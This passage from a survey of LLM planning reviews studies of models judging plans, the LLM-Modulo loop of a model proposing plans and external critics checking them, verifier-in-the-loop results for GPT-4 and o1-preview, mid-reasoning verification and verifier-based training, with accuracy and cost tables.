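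Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. Across all models and methods, the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Even o1-preview had recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Recognising that a problem is unsolvable is a different ability from checking a plan, because correctly rejecting many plans does not show that every other plan would fail.

### Reasoning models as judges

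Reasoning models are much better at judging small plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time, and GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly rejecting valid plans, while GPT-5 rarely rejected valid plans or accepted invalid ones.

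A better judge doesn't always make self-critique more useful. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

The gain from using a judge is how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. If a model solves 40% of problems and 60% of the answers its judge accepts are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points. If the judge accepts everything, the gain is zero.

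Reasoning models gained very little from judging their own answers and more from judging answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues think this is partly because reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from two older families. Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so a model that rechecks its work may miss its original mistake.

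The study also gives some support to the optimists' premise. Judges improved results more on Sudoku and logic problems, where checking is much quicker than solving, than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. This pattern would be surprising if difficulty were irrelevant to language models.

Later evidence gives more support to the position paper's remark about corrections data. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics. Rewarding correct solutions did not make the models correspondingly better at judging their own work. When the researchers instead rewarded correct judgements, the models became better at both judging and solving. A program produced the labels for this training by comparing answers with a reference solution, so the models did not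 rely only on their own judgements to improve.

Outside small formal problems, even the best models are poor at checking solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether 19 models can write programs that check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but every model's programs were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions.

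### Accuracy without a guarantee

Some LLMs can verify plans, or improve them by self-critique, when the problems are small and formally defined, which contradicts the claim that LLMs can do neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, improved its plans by self-critique, and GPT-5 judges plans for such problems almost perfectly. But at 99.6% accuracy, about four verdicts in every thousand are still wrong, and nothing in the model's answer reliably identifies them. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake each time.

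Ramani and colleagues tried to get a guarantee by having GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model, which a conventional program then checked. Accuracy fell to 95.9%, excluding the 6.9% of cases that gave no usable result. The program's checks were sound, but they applied only to GPT-5's translation, which sometimes did not match the original plan.

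## Pairing a language model with an external verifier

Kambhampati and colleagues wanted a system that could guarantee that its plans were correct, so they proposed having a language model guess plans and other programs check them. They named the design LLM-Modulo after SAT Modulo Theories, a technique in which a general logic solver proposes a solution and specialised solvers test it against the rules of a domain such as arithmetic.

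### One cycle of the loop

Suppose someone wants to visit three cities in a week for less than $1,500. One cycle goes like this:

1. The user states the problem. The LLM can help fill in what is missing, such as the number of travellers.
2. The LLM writes a candidate itinerary.
3. A "reformulator", usually an LLM too, translates the itinerary for each critic. A budget critic needs a list of prices, for example, and a timing critic needs a timeline.
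4. Hard critics test correctness. They check that the total stays under $1,500 and that each flight leaves from the city where the traveller is. For a PDDL problem, VAL does this job. A simulator can do it too.
5. Soft critics judge style and preferences, such as whether the days are too crowded. An LLM can play this role, because no formal standard exists for it to violate.
6. A controller pools the criticism into a backprompt, a new prompt telling the model that its last plan failed. The backprompt may contain only "try again", the first error, or every error. Some critics also suggest repairs.
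7. The LLM writes another candidate, and the cycle repeats until every hard critic accepts or the attempts run out.

Only the hard critics have a veto, so the system can return a valid plan that a soft critic dislikes.

People take part at two points. Once per domain, the LLM drafts a description of the available actions, their preconditions and their effects, and an expert corrects it. Once per problem, the user clarifies the request. Nobody corrects plans inside the loop, because a hard problem could take more rounds than a person has time to read, and because the person could unknowingly steer the LLM to the right answer (the Clever Hans effect).

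When an LLM serves as a translator for a classical planner, the whole request has to fit the planner's notation. In LLM-Modulo, each critic only has to check its own part of the problem, so a developer can add a budget critic to a timing critic without building a planner that handles money and time together. LLM-Modulo also differs from self-critique, in which the model itself determines when to stop.

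### What the guarantee covers

LLM-Modulo is sound if its hard critics are sound, because it outputs only plans they approve. But a critic checks a plan against a description of the world, and an LLM may have helped write that description. If the LLM omits that a museum closes on Mondays and the expert reviewing the description doesn't notice, the loop will certify a Monday visit. A reformulator can also mistranslate a plan, so that the critic approves a different plan from the one the model proposed.

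Completeness depends on the LLM, since the critics cannot accept a valid plan that it never proposes. The loop also cannot show that a problem has no solution.

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 backprompts, the Arizona State group's scores rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, but only to about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. Even the Blocksworld figure is lower than one might expect. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each guess, and the guesses are independent, its chance of solving it within k guesses is

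1 − (1 − p)^k.

GPT-4 solved about 35% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems in one attempt. With p = 0.35 and k = 15, the formula gives 99.8%.

The gap has two likely causes. A model that has just seen its failed plan may write a similar one, so the guesses aren't independent. Also, p varies between problems. If a model had a 44% chance of solving each of 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest, its success rate would average 35% on one attempt and level off at 80% with repeated attempts.

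An experiment by Stechly and colleagues helps separate the two. They sent GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. The last column of the table shows the full loop, in which the prompt contained all the earlier attempts and the first error in each.

| Task (100 problems each) | One attempt | Same prompt, 15 tries | Same prompt, 25 tries | Loop with first error, 15 rounds |
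|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 42% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 9% | 14% | 8% |

When the prompt is the same each time, one guess can't influence the next. After 15 guesses, the formula still predicts over 99% for Blocksworld and 46% for Mystery Blocksworld, far above the actual scores. The shortfall must therefore come from differences between problems. GPT-4 had almost no chance of solving some of them, even with more guesses.

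Repeating the prompt kept most of the benefit of the loop. It did about as well as detailed criticism on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and it caught up on the Game of 24 with ten more tries, which used few extra tokens because the prompts didn't grow. Criticism clearly helped only on ordinary Blocksworld. The verifier was essential, though. Choosing the most common of 15 answers instead gave scores barely different from those for a single attempt. For GPT-4, then, reliably checking whether an answer was correct mattered more than much of the process of combining and wording criticism.

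### Travel planning

Blocksworld already has good planners, so travel planning is a better test of the framework's intended use. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the group used a benchmark of travel requests in ordinary language, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with the best prompting methods. Critics checked each plan against constraints such as the budget and common-sense requirements such as visiting a variety of attractions. Each critic gave a yes or no with a message describing any problem, and the loop ran for at most ten rounds. This raised the success rate sixfold, but only to about 4%.

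The critics came from the benchmark's own scoring rules, so the loop could test each itinerary against the criteria that would later decide its score, while a model working alone got no such feedback. This is a legitimate use of the framework because those rules define the task, but it tilts the comparison in the loop's favor, and in a real application someone first has to write the critics.

An LLM can do much of that work. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), a follow-up on travel and scheduling tasks, GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that performed as well as the benchmark's own code after minor fixes to syntax and function calls. But the model had the relevant context for each task, and a benchmark's rules are more clearly defined than the requirements of most real trips.

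### A reasoning model in the loop

The gains were much larger with a better generator. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), an early version of their journal study of o1, tested o1-preview in a loop with sound verifiers. The loop ran for up to ten rounds, ending earlier when the scores levelled off or it became too expensive.

| Task | Problems | Alone | With verifier | Cost alone | Cost with verifier |
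|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 110 | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 50 | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 180 | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 200 | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

Total costs rose steeply, but the loop solved many more problems. The cost per solved problem fell from about $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld, hardly changed in travel planning ($3.79 alone and $3.69 with the verifier), and rose from about $6 to $8.50 in Sokoban. The verifier also makes it possible to tell which problems remain unsolved. In Blocksworld, o1-preview alone returned 26 right plans and 84 wrong ones, whereas with a verifier it returned 108 valid plans and left two problems unsolved.

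Adding a verifier raised the smaller o1-mini's score in Sokoban only from six to seven problems out of 55, so a verifier can't make up for a model that almost never proposes a valid plan. On easier tasks, a cheap model with a verifier may be enough. In calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini with a verifier and up to 50 rounds reached 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

### Checking while the model works

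A verifier that checks only the finished answer can catch a mistake too late for an agent, a system that uses tools and acts as it goes. Kambhampati and colleagues warned in 2024 against confusing acting with planning, after frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangChain had made it easy for models to call outside services. An agent can sometimes do without a plan if it can see its mistakes and undo them. But in Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, and many actions outside games, such as payments, are also hard to reverse.

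In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, run the verifier while the model is still reasoning. They call this approach LLM-Process-Modulo. The system periodically starts a copy of the model and prompts it to report the progress so far, such as the moves already made in a maze. Ordinary programs check that report while the original model keeps writing. If they find a violation, the system discards everything written since the checkpoint, inserts the criticism and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, it gives no answer. Before the model changes something in the outside world, such as a customer's account, the system waits for the check to finish.

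With the same verifiers and a budget of four attempts, checking during the reasoning scored higher than checking only the final answer, at 97.9% against 88.8% on maze questions and 76.5% against 64.0% on a coding task. The maze scores differ partly because the reasoning contains the whole path, which gives a verifier more to check than a final answer that may be just a number of turns. When the same check applies to both the reasoning and the answer, picking a correct answer from several independent attempts can work better. In an earlier version of the study, doing this with four attempts solved 97.4% of large logic puzzles, compared with 89.6% for checking during the reasoning, but it used about four times as many tokens.

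The largest gain was in a simulated customer-service job at a telecom company, where an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion parameters completed 32% of the tasks alone and 88% with verifiers. Verifiers that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from the company's written policy raised the score only to 42%. The researchers then studied failed runs and added rules that the policy had left out or stated wrongly, which raised the score to 71%. For example, a data top-up had to be exactly 2 GB, but the policy said at most 2 GB. Adding a small language model that read each request and listed the actions it required raised the score to 88%. This last check is not guaranteed to be correct, because the small model can misread the request.

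Bhat and colleagues also had an LLM write verifiers in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, along with proofs that each one matched a formal version of the policy. These verifiers scored 84%. A person then has to check only the formal policy, not the code, but a proof can't show that the policy is missing a rule. When the policy was vague, as in a set of agent safety tests, the verifiers also tended to block harmless actions.

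### Verification during training

Developers can also use a verifier during training, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 on automatically checked answers. In their 2025 essay, Kambhampati and colleagues call this "train time LLM-Modulo" and describe it as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The model still guesses and the verifier still checks, but training now uses the results to update the model. It becomes less likely to produce candidates that the verifier would reject, so it needs fewer tries.

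On this account, compilation is partial and has to proceed in stages, because a model trained on problems of one size soon stops producing good guesses as the problems grow. A trained model should therefore do well on problems similar to those it was trained on and fail on less similar ones.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used a verifier to train a very small model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen. They first trained it on plans written by a classical planner for ten competition domains. Then they trained it with rewards from the verifier VAL: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for an executable plan that missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan with an impossible action. This second stage raised the model's score on new problems from those ten domains from 52% to 78%, but it solved none of 500 problems from two other domains. Most of its plans for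 those problems used actions correctly but looped without reaching the goal.

Training the model for longer to imitate the planner's plans also scored zero on the new domains, despite 83% on the familiar ones, so the failure wasn't specific to training with a verifier. Ten domains and a tiny model may be too little for generalising to new domains. By contrast, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro coped with random names in domains it did not recognise, though its training may have included similar problems.

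The compilation account plausibly explains how reasoning models improved, but it doesn't show that they can't plan. A trained model that answers without a checker is in autonomous mode, even if verifiers were used to train it. Calling the result retrieval doesn't show that the model can't plan either. If retrieval includes producing a valid plan for a new problem with meaningless names, then a system that retrieves can also plan.

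The account does support another part of the position, that a model needs a reliable source of outside correction. "LLMs Can't Plan" even suggested that plans approved by LLM-Modulo would make better training data. Training doesn't guarantee correct plans, so a reasoning model's plans still need checking.

### When a planner exists, and when no verifier does

LLM-Modulo looks wasteful for problems that a classical planner can solve, such as stacking blocks, where it might run o1-preview seven times. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on such problems.

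The case for LLM-Modulo rests on problems that no single planner covers. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of NASA missions, where human and automated reviewers each examine a plan from their own perspective and can at most certify that they have "no objection". Software is another example, since programmers have tests but no general solver that writes the program. Travel planning is a less clear example, because once someone has specified the budget, dates and connections precisely enough for critics to check, a conventional constraint solver may be able to search for an itinerary too. The LLM is most useful where critics can check a proposal but nobody has a practical way to search for one.

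Many real tasks lack a sound verifier. The framework can still use partial critics, simulators and LLM judges, but its guarantee then covers only the properties that the hard critics check. For a wedding, a program can confirm that the venue and the caterer are free on the same day and that the total is within budget, but not that two estranged relatives will tolerate sharing a table. An LLM critic can assess the seating plan, but its assessment isn't guaranteed to be correct.
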